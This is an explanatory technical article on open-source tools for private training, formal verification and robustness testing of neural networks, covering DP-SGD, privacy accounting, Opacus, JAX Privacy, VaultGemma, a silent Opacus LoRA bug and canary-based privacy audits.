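# Open-source tools for private training, formal verification and robustness testing of neural networks

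## What do these tools check, and for whom?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure fits to data, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what a large network will do just by reading those numbers, so people who rely on one need another way to check its maker's claims. Researchers and companies publish free software for this. Some of these tools train a network so that it reveals little about any one person's data. Others prove that a network satisfies a stated rule, or attack it to measure how easily it goes wrong.

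Suppose a hospital screens chest X-rays with a network that a company trained on earlier patients' X-rays. The network takes an image and returns a result such as a 78% chance of pneumonia, an example from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). The earlier patients want to know whether their records are safe, the hospital wants to know whether the product works as advertised, and a regulator may have to approve it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which proposes using secure hardware to produce evidence of private training, describes a similar arrangement. The people who supply the data cannot watch the training, so they depend on the regulator. The company has a motive to weaken the privacy steps because that can make the model more accurate.

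Buyers face the same difficulty. In announcing its guidelines on privacy claims, the US standards agency NIST notes that a vendor may promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST (2025) wrote the guidelines for readers of all backgrounds, including policy makers and business owners.

### Networks and training

The hospital's network is a classifier, a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its input is an image, represented as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The list passes through a series of layers made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total, z. A common choice is ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative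 one with zero.

Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.3, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.4. The total is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, and ReLU passes on 0.3. With a bias of −0.9, the total would be −0.2 and the neuron would output 0. ReLU's kink at zero makes networks useful, because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. It also makes them hard to analyse, because every neuron can be in two states.

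The last layer produces a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The network's parameters are its weights and biases. Most of the medical classifiers that Knolle and colleagues trained had about 1.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

Training starts from random parameters. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss is a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little. In one training step the computer takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

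new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × average gradient

If a parameter is 0.50, its average gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. Training repeats this step many thousands of times to lower the loss. A patient's X-ray influences the finished network only through the gradients it contributes, which is where tools for private training intervene. An attacker can use the same calculus on a finished network, holding the parameters fixed and changing the pixels to raise the loss.

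### Three claims and the evidence for them

**The model does not expose anyone's records.** The usual test of this claim is a membership inference attack, in which someone who holds a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The attack works because networks tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. Membership can be harmless if the training set covers the general population, but Knolle and colleagues point out that for a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, membership reveals that the person has cancer.

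Tools for private training build in a guarantee called differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output of a computation. The privacy budget, ε, sets this limit. A smaller ε means more privacy, but how small it should be is a policy question. The standard training method, DP-SGD, achieves differential privacy by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Without differential privacy, there is no formal barrier between the data and an attacker, according to *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a study of private training on medical images.

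This guarantee is a property of the training procedure, and an outsider cannot confirm it by testing the finished product. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a construction that a dishonest company could use. The company offers a training service that is private for almost every dataset. If a dataset contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, the service switches to a method with no privacy at all. An auditor without the key will never trigger the switch, however many datasets they send, so they need evidence from inside the training run.

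A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property for every input in a given set, such as "the model never does X on these inputs." This property, called the specification, consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example, in which f(x) = x and the claim is that f(x) is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. The claim is false because x = 0.99 is a counterexample. A verifier should return a counterexample when a claim is false and a proof when it is true, if it finishes in time.

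For the hospital, a specification might take one X-ray that shows pneumonia and require that the label stay the same however someone alters up to r pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method that determines whether an image classifier meets a specification of this form, and names medical imaging as a possible use. The proof covers only that one X-ray, but a hospital would prefer a proof for every real image of pneumonia under every small change, an aim that *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) states in general terms. Nobody can write down the set of all real images as a formula, so that paper substitutes the images that a second, image-generating network can produce. The proof's relevance then depends on how well those images represent real ones.

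Robustness libraries test whether a model resists deliberate attack. They search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. The search usually follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and stays within a perturbation radius r, the largest change allowed. The libraries typically report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the stated attack. For each of those inputs, the search found no adversarial example, but one may still exist within r.

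A proof can also support this claim if the specification covers every change the attacker could make, but specifications rarely do. For example, a proof about altering five pixels doesn't cover a scan that someone has darkened or rotated.

### Why no claim implies another

Suppose the company delivers a network that labels every X-ray "no pneumonia". Its output does not depend on the training data, so it reveals nothing about the patients in that data. No change to an image can alter its answer, so if 95% of the hospital's test images show no pneumonia, its robust accuracy is 95% against any attack. But it breaks the most important rule the hospital could set, never to clear an image that shows pneumonia.

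An engineer could copy patients' records into spare parameters that an otherwise excellent network always multiplies by zero. Every proof about the network's outputs and every attack on them would give the same result as before, but anyone who downloaded the file could read the records.

Both cases are artificial, but experiments with ordinary networks support the same conclusion. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on networks trained with six defences against adversarial examples. All six defences, including three that trained the network against a proved worst case, made membership easier to infer. Compared with attacks on an undefended network, the attacker's advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large on a set of face photographs and up to 3.5 times as large on CIFAR10,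 a standard set of small colour images. The likely reason is that robust training fixes the network's answers in a small region around each training example, which gives each example more influence.

Whether private training harms robustness is less settled. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) found private models less robust than non-private ones. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation, proved for a simple ReLU network: the noise added for privacy leaves behind features unrelated to the classes, which an attacker can exploit. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) reports the opposite result for a private model trained from a pre-trained network with carefully chosen settings. At ε = 2 on CIFAR10, that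 model reached 72% robust accuracy under one attack and 69% under another, 9 and 16 percentage points better than the non-private model.

These results are compatible because the outcome depends on the settings and the starting point. But a buyer cannot use a privacy guarantee to infer or rule out either robustness or proofs of robustness. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu and Ashari Ghomi (2023) found that standard private training was not enough for strong proofs, and had to change the training method to get both privacy and strong proofs.

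### Why a failed attack is not a proof

The basic obstacle to checking a neural network is the number of possible inputs. If an attacker can make each pixel of a 64-by-64-pixel X-ray one shade lighter, make it one shade darker or leave it unchanged, the number of possible images has 1,955 digits. A search can try only a minute fraction of them, whereas a verifier analyzes whole regions of inputs at once. This is why *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reserves "verification" for techniques that give provable guarantees and treats testing and adversarial attack separately.

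Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the input that caused the failure. A proof of safety is harder to check because it requires a more complicated certificate and a separate program to verify it (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) makes this point about membership inference, where a stronger attack could always exist. Researchers have repeatedly found such attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that better membership tests showed existing defences to be less effective than their inventors had reported. Boenisch and colleagues found that some settings for private training produce gradients that mislead attacks, so the network looks safer than it is.

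An average can also hide failures. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 networks on each of seven medical datasets and measured the attack's success for each patient. The attack did little better than guessing across all patients, but it was almost always right for a small group. This group was larger for larger networks, and included about one in ten patients for one large network trained on skin images.

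To interpret any of these results, a reader needs to know the threat model, which describes the attacker that the test or guarantee assumes. NIST (2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning and describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A hospital that keeps its neural network on its own server might care most about black-box attacks, but if it publishes the parameters, it has to consider white-box ones.

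The result often depends on the choice of threat model. According to NIST, the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. It recommends testing with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Real attackers may also use methods the researchers never modelled. In one case NIST cites, researchers studied 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

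Privacy guarantees also depend on assumptions of this kind. Knolle and colleagues found that even with strong protection (ε = 1), the attack did better against some patients than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered single records, and many patients had contributed several.

### What open source adds

An open-source licence lets anyone read, run, change and share a program. Outside checkers can therefore repeat a developer's robustness test to see whether they get the same result, or try a stronger attack. They can also check whether the training code adds the noise that privacy requires. Brundage, Avin and colleagues counted this openness to broad scrutiny among the main strengths of open-source projects in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020).

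An open-source licence gives a checker access to the tool, but not to the network under test, its training data or a record of the training run. If the network is public, outsiders can still do a good deal. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray classifiers using a third that was already available, and their method does not need a graphics processor. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of that success may reflect differences between the two hospital datasets, but a real attacker would benefit from them too.

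Open code can also depend on closed software. Several verifiers can pass some calculations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Academics can get it free, but most other users have to pay, and its source code is not public. A regulator without a licence may be unable to repeat a proof even though the verifier's code is public. CUDA, the Nvidia software that many of these tools use to run on graphics processors, is free but largely closed. Anyone planning an independent check should look at a tool's dependencies as well as its licence.

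The table lists the main libraries by family, though some belong to more than one. For example, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers both adversarial examples and attacks on training data, according to its OECD catalogue page.

| Tool family | What it yields | Main libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | A guarantee built into training | Opacus, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy |
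| Federated and encrypted training | Limits on who sees the data during training | Flower, PySyft, CrypTen |
| Privacy attacks | Leaks found, or a failed search | TensorFlow Privacy, ML Privacy Meter, ART |
| Verifiers | A proof or a counterexample | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, NNV |
| Robustness tests for classifiers | Failures found, or a failed search | ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, AutoAttack |
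| Robustness tests for language models | Failures found, or a failed search | garak, PyRIT, TextAttack |

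## How do differential privacy libraries train a model, and what do they guarantee?

Libraries for private training add randomness to training, so the company in the hospital example could plausibly have produced the same network without any one patient's X-ray. The main free libraries are Opacus, from Meta, and JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, from Google.

### What the privacy budget means

Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, explains the idea with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else says yes 25% of the time, so a yes is only three times as likely from a user, and nobody can be sure what one person's answer means. The total still gives an estimate of the share of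 people who use drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin, which leaves 150 out of roughly 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

Differential privacy turns this factor of three into a general limit. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

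Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is 0. In private training, M is the whole training run, and its output is the trained parameters. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) points out that because the limit is a ratio, even very unlikely outputs must have approximately the same probability under both datasets.

The δ term relaxes this limit slightly. *DP-Adam-AC* (Yang, 2025) describes δ as the probability of violating the stricter limit in which δ is 0. It needs to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Developers therefore tend to choose a δ no larger than about one divided by the number of records.

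The definition also limits how confidently an attacker can infer that a record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the network multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the probability that training produces that network with the record to the probability that it does so without the record. If δ is close to zero, this ratio is at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that the record was included.

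| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, a value researchers often use for language models, the limit on what an attacker can learn rules out almost nothing. But the limit applies to an attacker who already has every other record in the dataset. The analysis may also let the attacker see every intermediate version of the model, which *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) calls unreasonable. Real attackers usually learn much less than the limit allows.

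### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose a network has two parameters and a batch contains two X-rays, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The length of a gradient, called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so these two have norms of 5 and 0.5. The developer has set the clipping norm, C, to 1. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient longer than C until its norm equals C and leaves shorter ones unchanged. So (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), (0.3, 0.4) stays the same, and the two now sum to (0.9, 1.2).

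Without clipping, the sum would have been (3.3, 4.4), and removing the first X-ray would have moved it by 5. A more unusual image might have moved it by 500, and no fixed amount of noise could hide every possible change. After clipping, removing any one record moves the sum by at most 1.

The program then adds a random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each entry of the sum. The standard deviation of this noise is C times a setting called the noise multiplier, σ. In the introductory example on PyTorch's page for Opacus, C is 1.0 and σ is 1.1. If the random numbers are −0.7 and 0.4, the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.6). Dividing by the expected batch size of 2 gives (0.1, 0.8). The program then updates the parameters as in ordinary training. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two parameters fall by 0.001 and 0.008.

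In such a small batch, the noise is about as large as the signal. A thousand clipped gradients pointing the same way would add up to a vector of length 1,000, while the noise in each entry would still have a standard deviation of 1.1. A larger model takes in more noise overall for the same signal, because the program adds noise to every parameter but limits each gradient to the same maximum length however many parameters it covers. These effects help explain why *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a privately trained language model, mainly advises using a much smaller model and much larger batches than you would without privacy.

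Clipping also reduces how much the network learns from examples with long gradients. The X-ray with gradient (3, 4), for instance, contributed only a fifth of its full correction. Long gradients tend to come from examples that the network gets badly wrong, which are often the rare ones.

### Adding up the budget

Each step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and a training run has thousands of steps. If two procedures are each ε-differentially private and use independent randomness, publishing both results is 2ε-differentially private, because the probabilities multiply. This property, called composition, also applies across runs, so a company that trains ten networks on the same X-rays and publishes them all has to add up the ten privacy budgets.

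Simple addition greatly overstates the total for a long run, because it assumes the worst luck at every step. Libraries instead use a privacy accountant, code that adds up the budget spent over all steps more carefully. A common type measures the gap between the two output distributions with a quantity called the Rényi divergence, which depends on a number α greater than 1. If each record has probability q of entering a batch, Yang gives the cost of one step, for whole-number values of α, as

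R(α) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σⱼ (α choose j) × qʲ × (1 − q)^(α−j) × e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²))

where j runs from 0 to α. These costs simply add up. After T steps, the accountant tries many values of α and reports the smallest result of

ε = T × R(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 steps on 60,000 X-rays, with q = 0.01 (about 600 images per batch), a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 0.00001. The smallest ε is about 2.5, at α = 8. If every X-ray were used in every step with the same noise, ε would be above 600. Random sampling lowers ε this much because any given record is absent from 99% of the steps, and an attacker can't tell which steps included it.

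The formula holds only if the program picks each record independently, a method called Poisson sampling. Ordinary training code shuffles the data and works through it in batches of a fixed size. McKenna and colleagues note that researchers commonly use shuffling in private training too. Replacing Poisson sampling with shuffling has little effect on accuracy, but it invalidates the reported guarantee. Shuffling is tempting because Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, and some software has to recompile the training step for each new size. Poisson sampling also requires fast access to random records in a dataset that may not fit in memory.

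*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Google's model of the same name, describes a training run that dealt with these problems at scale. The model has 1 billion parameters, and its training records are sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). The run had 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Its privacy budget was ε = 2.0 with δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The program sampled sequences at random, filled any empty places with dummy sequences and trimmed batches that were too large. The privacy accounting allowed for the trimming, and the padding took up less than 2% of a batch.

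Google used an accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two datasets. This usually certifies a smaller ε than the Rényi formula for the same run. The tighter calculation lets a developer add less noise for the same guarantee, which makes the model more accurate.

### Why private training needs so much memory

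Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, which a graphics processor can compute without separating the examples. DP-SGD must compute the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. The obvious method stores a full gradient for every example in the batch, which takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters. For a medical classifier with 1.5 million parameters, at four bytes per number, a batch of 1,024 needs about 6 gigabytes just to store these gradients. A model with a billion parameters would need about 4,000 gigabytes at the same batch size.

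Ghost clipping avoids this by finding each gradient's length, or norm, without building the gradient. In a linear layer, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, one example's gradient is a grid of numbers. Each entry is an input times an error signal, which measures how the loss responds to one of the outputs. If the inputs are (1, 2, 2) and the error signals are (3, 4), the grid contains 3, 4, 6, 8, 6 and 8, and its norm is 15. Multiplying the norm of the inputs, 3, by the norm of the error signals, 5, gives the same result. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the grid has a million entries, but the shortcut uses only the 2,000 numbers that training has already stored.

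Once the program has every norm, it multiplies each example's loss by C divided by the norm of that example's gradient, or by 1 if the norm is already at most C. It then computes the gradient of the sum of the scaled losses in the ordinary way. In the two-X-ray example the multipliers are 0.2 and 1, and 0.2 × (3, 4) + (0.3, 0.4) is again (0.9, 1.2). This method requires a second backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. For layers that lack the shortcut, Opacus builds the per-example gradients one layer at a time, computes their norms and then discards the gradients.

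PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* reports a test on BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters. The developers trained only its last three layers, about 7.6 million parameters, on a processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Ghost clipping could handle a batch of 1,024 examples, compared with roughly 256 for the older method. The table gives peak memory and time per step.

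| Batch size | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, storing gradients | DP-SGD, ghost clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.24 GB, 0.15 s | 1.14 GB, 0.21 s | 0.36 GB, 0.21 s |
| 128 | 1.04 GB, 0.55 s | 4.55 GB, 0.68 s | 1.32 GB, 0.67 s |
| 512 | 5.27 GB, 2.1 s | Out of memory | 5.27 GB, 2.5 s |
| 1,024 | 12.7 GB, 4.2 s | Out of memory | 12.7 GB, 5.0 s |

The second pass cost little time here because most of the model was frozen. Opacus's first version of ghost clipping covered only linear layers.

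JAX Privacy splits each batch into small groups instead of using ghost clipping. It computes a separate gradient for each example in one group at a time, clips these gradients and adds them to a running total. The user sets the group size, trading memory against speed. McKenna and colleagues decided against ghost clipping because, they say, it has to be built into each type of layer, usually needs two backward passes and takes considerable expertise to check.

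### Spreading a model over several processors

Ghost clipping does not help if the model is too big for one graphics processor. Opacus could already use several processors, but each had to hold a complete copy of the model. A newer option splits, or shards, the parameters and gradients across the processors and gathers each layer's parameters only when the computation reaches that layer.

PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes tests on machines with eight processors. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, sharding allowed batches 2.6 times as large as the older method did. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the older method ran out of memory with a single example per processor. Sharding allowed eight per processor, which made it possible to train nearly the whole model privately. On a reduced version of the task that both methods could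 run, sharding was 1.65 times as fast at the same batch size.

Most people who adapt a large model use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, about 6.8 million in the Llama test. Storing a gradient for each example takes little memory at that size. Private training with stored gradients processed 17,530 tokens per second, only 4% fewer than training without privacy. Ghost clipping processed 11,602 because it still needed the second pass. Turning on every memory-saving feature can therefore slow training down.

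Reducing numerical precision also saves time and memory, but it can lower accuracy when combined with the noise added for privacy. In PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus*, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers roughly halved peak memory and made training steps two to six times as fast. The switch did not affect accuracy in ordinary training, but it reduced accuracy when the developers privately trained BERT's last layers. Keeping the stored parameters at 32 bits restored accuracy, and 16-bit training with LoRA did not reduce it.

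### Choosing between the three libraries

Teams usually choose a library that works with the framework they have already used to write their model. Opacus works with PyTorch. The user passes the model, the optimiser (the code that updates the parameters) and the data loader to an object called PrivacyEngine, which returns private versions of all three. The rest of the training code can stay almost the same. The method needs a separate gradient for every example, so layers that mix examples, such as batch normalisation, do not work. Opacus includes a tool that finds these layers and replaces them where it can.

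JAX Privacy gives researchers separate components for selecting batches, clipping, adding noise, accounting and auditing. It also has a simpler interface for models written in the neural network library Keras. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) reports that the library supports methods in which the noise at one step depends on the noise at earlier steps. Some of the noise then cancels out over the training run, which can make the model more accurate for the same privacy budget.

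TensorFlow Privacy is the oldest of the three. It mainly provides private replacements for standard optimisers, and later versions added faster clipping for common layers.

| | Opacus | JAX Privacy | TensorFlow Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX, Keras | TensorFlow, Keras |
| Distinctive features | Ghost clipping, sharding, lower precision | Choice of sampling and noise methods, audit tools | Private versions of standard optimisers |
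| Main limits | Ghost clipping needs support for each layer type; sharding excludes layers that share parameters | More work outside the Keras interface | Few signs of recent development |
| Newest release | 1.6.0, May 2026 | 2.0.0, April 2026 | 0.9.0, about 2024 |

Opacus and JAX Privacy are both under active development. PyTorch's *Releases* lists sharding and lower precision among the additions in Opacus 1.6.0, along with a mode that leaves the model's structure unchanged so that other popular libraries can still recognise it. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, dates JAX Privacy 2.0.0 to 17 April 2026, nine months after version 1.0.0. Google's *JAX Privacy documentation* describes the library as still in development, and the short gap between major versions also suggests that users should expect changes.

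Development of TensorFlow Privacy has slowed. In March 2026, the newest release on Cloudsmith's *tensorflow-privacy* page was two years old. Work continued after that release, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded code changes as late as April 2025, along with 130 open issues. There is little reason to start a new project with the library, though a team with an existing TensorFlow system may have good reason to keep using it.

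McKenna and colleagues compared training speeds on one consumer graphics card. JAX Privacy ran at 41–50% of ordinary JAX's speed for image networks, 62–75% for transformers (the design behind most language models) and 80–100% for another type of sequence model. Opacus ran at about 64% of ordinary PyTorch's speed for the two transformers it completed, but only 10–18% for image networks. The figures show that the overhead depends heavily on the type of model. They are a weak basis for ranking the libraries, because they come from JAX Privacy's own developers and use each library's default settings, which leave ghost clipping off in Opacus.

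### VaultGemma and the cost in accuracy

Most private language models start from a model trained without privacy and are then fine-tuned with DP-SGD, so the guarantee applies only to the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorised earlier is still in its parameters. Google trained VaultGemma privately from the start, using clipping and noise code from JAX Privacy, and published the parameters. At its release, it was the largest open model trained this way.

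The run took a lot of compute, processing about 53 trillion tokens (steps × batch size × sequence length), or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. The resulting model scored well below Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of about the same size, and close to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
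| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of Gemma 3's lead over VaultGemma probably comes from better methods rather than from training without privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

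The gap is widest on recalling facts, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied why in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when its original training data was collected. They asked it to write articles on those topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The average was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so training on the articles at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain in accuracy about them.

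The private models made false statements instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. The private models often scored better on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so someone who checks only that score could approve a private model that gets more facts wrong. The differences were modest and the automatic scoring was imperfect, but people who checked a sample of the claims also found more unsupported ones from the private model.

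### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document becomes several records, and several short documents can share one. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The simplest way to calculate a guarantee for all seven copies together is to multiply ε by seven, which gives ε = 14 and lets the probability of an output change by a factor of more than a million. A person whose home address appears on a hundred web pages gets no meaningful protection. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom. A hospital usually can, so it should count each patient, with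 all their X-rays, as one record.

Repetition also affects which facts the model can learn. Sinha and McKenna write that if only one sequence contains a fact, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many do, it can generally supply it. This slightly overstates the guarantee, since ε = 2 still allows one sequence to make an answer about seven times as likely. But the principle is sound, and it reduces accuracy as well as protecting privacy. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. At stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies they tried. A hospital has the same problem with a disease that appears in only a few X-rays.

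Google's own memorisation test makes it easy to read too much into the guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas the earlier Gemma models all showed some. But most text sampled at random occurs only once in the training data, and models rarely memorise such text even without differential privacy.

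In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. In one case, VaultGemma received the first half of a hash, a random-looking string of characters, and produced the second half, which it could hardly have guessed. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they couldn't count how often VaultGemma had seen each passage. Their result does not contradict the guarantee, which never covered repeated text, but it shows that "no detectable memorisation" does not mean the model never reproduces its training data.

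Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people in general. If a network learns that a certain shadow on an X-ray usually means pneumonia, it can reveal something about a patient who has that shadow, whether or not that patient's image was in the training data. Medical research depends on such conclusions, and no value of ε prevents them.

The guarantee covers what the company releases, which is normally the finished model. The company still sees every record during training unless it adds something like federated learning, which leaves the data with its owners. The stated ε is correct only if the code clips, samples and adds noise as the accountant's calculation requires.

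## How can private training go wrong without anyone noticing?

Private training can fail in two ways that ordinary monitoring misses. The model may learn nothing even though the privacy guarantee holds, or it may work well but reveal more about its training data than the stated ε allows. Developers will notice the first failure when they try to use the model, but the second is harder to notice because a leaky model can behave just like a private one.

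### Six training runs that changed nothing

In late November 2025, a researcher used Opacus to fine-tune two language models, each at three values of ε. The six runs took about 45 hours of GPU time and none produced a usable model, although the logs looked normal. The loss fell, the privacy accountant's total rose as expected and the program saved its checkpoints. Imran Ahamed, an Opacus contributor who helped find the cause, describes the failure in *The DP-LoRA silent corruption*.

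All six models were equally bad, which was suspicious. A smaller ε requires more noise, so the models with the strictest privacy budgets should have been the worst. The researcher compared one of the trained LoRA weights with its starting value and found no difference.

The bug report, Opacus issue 820, followed on 19 May 2026 and included a 30-line program that reproduced the problem. The program loaded GPT-2, added LoRA weights using the PEFT library, passed the model to Opacus and ran one training step. The weights did not change with PEFT 0.18.1, but they changed by 0.0001 with the older version 0.13.2. The reporter suspected that PEFT had renamed its parameters and that Opacus could no longer find them.

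Ahamed read the source code of both versions and found the same parameter names in each. The program also worked with every PEFT version that Ahamed tried on a Mac, which had no Nvidia graphics processor. This suggested that the problem was in how the program used the graphics processor. The program moved the data there but had no instruction to move the model. Iden Kalemaj, who maintains Opacus, suggested adding one, and the weights then changed during training with PEFT 0.18 too.

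Opacus attaches small pieces of code called hooks to a model to capture each example's gradient. According to Ahamed, the parameters reached the graphics processor only after this step, which left the hooks attached to parameters that the model no longer used. The test confirmed that the order of the steps matters, but not this exact mechanism. The safe order is to move the model to the graphics processor, add the LoRA weights, switch to training mode and then call Opacus. A similar mistake, replacing a model's parameters after creating the optimiser, usually stops the program with an error, according to *Optimizer step failing with opacus*, a thread on PyTorch's forum.

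Ahamed's explanation that the model received noise but no useful gradient is incomplete, because noise alone would have moved the weights. The optimiser was probably updating parameters outside the working model. The falling loss is also hard to explain if no weight moved, unless it was ordinary variation between batches. Either way, the privacy guarantee held, because the six models contained nothing from the training data.

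Ahamed recommends that before any long run, developers copy one trainable weight, run a single step and check whether the weight has changed. This would have caught the problem within seconds. But it can't detect a model whose updates are only noise, since noise also changes the weights. To rule that out, a developer can repeat the step on public data with the noise set to zero.

### Measuring leakage with planted records

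A privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on the privacy loss, assuming that the code is correct. A privacy audit attacks the trained models and calculates a lower limit from the results. If the lower limit is above the stated ε, the stated ε is too low.

The auditor picks an unusual record, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without. They then run a membership inference attack on each model. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack reports the canary when it was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it reports the canary when it wasn't. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so

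ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

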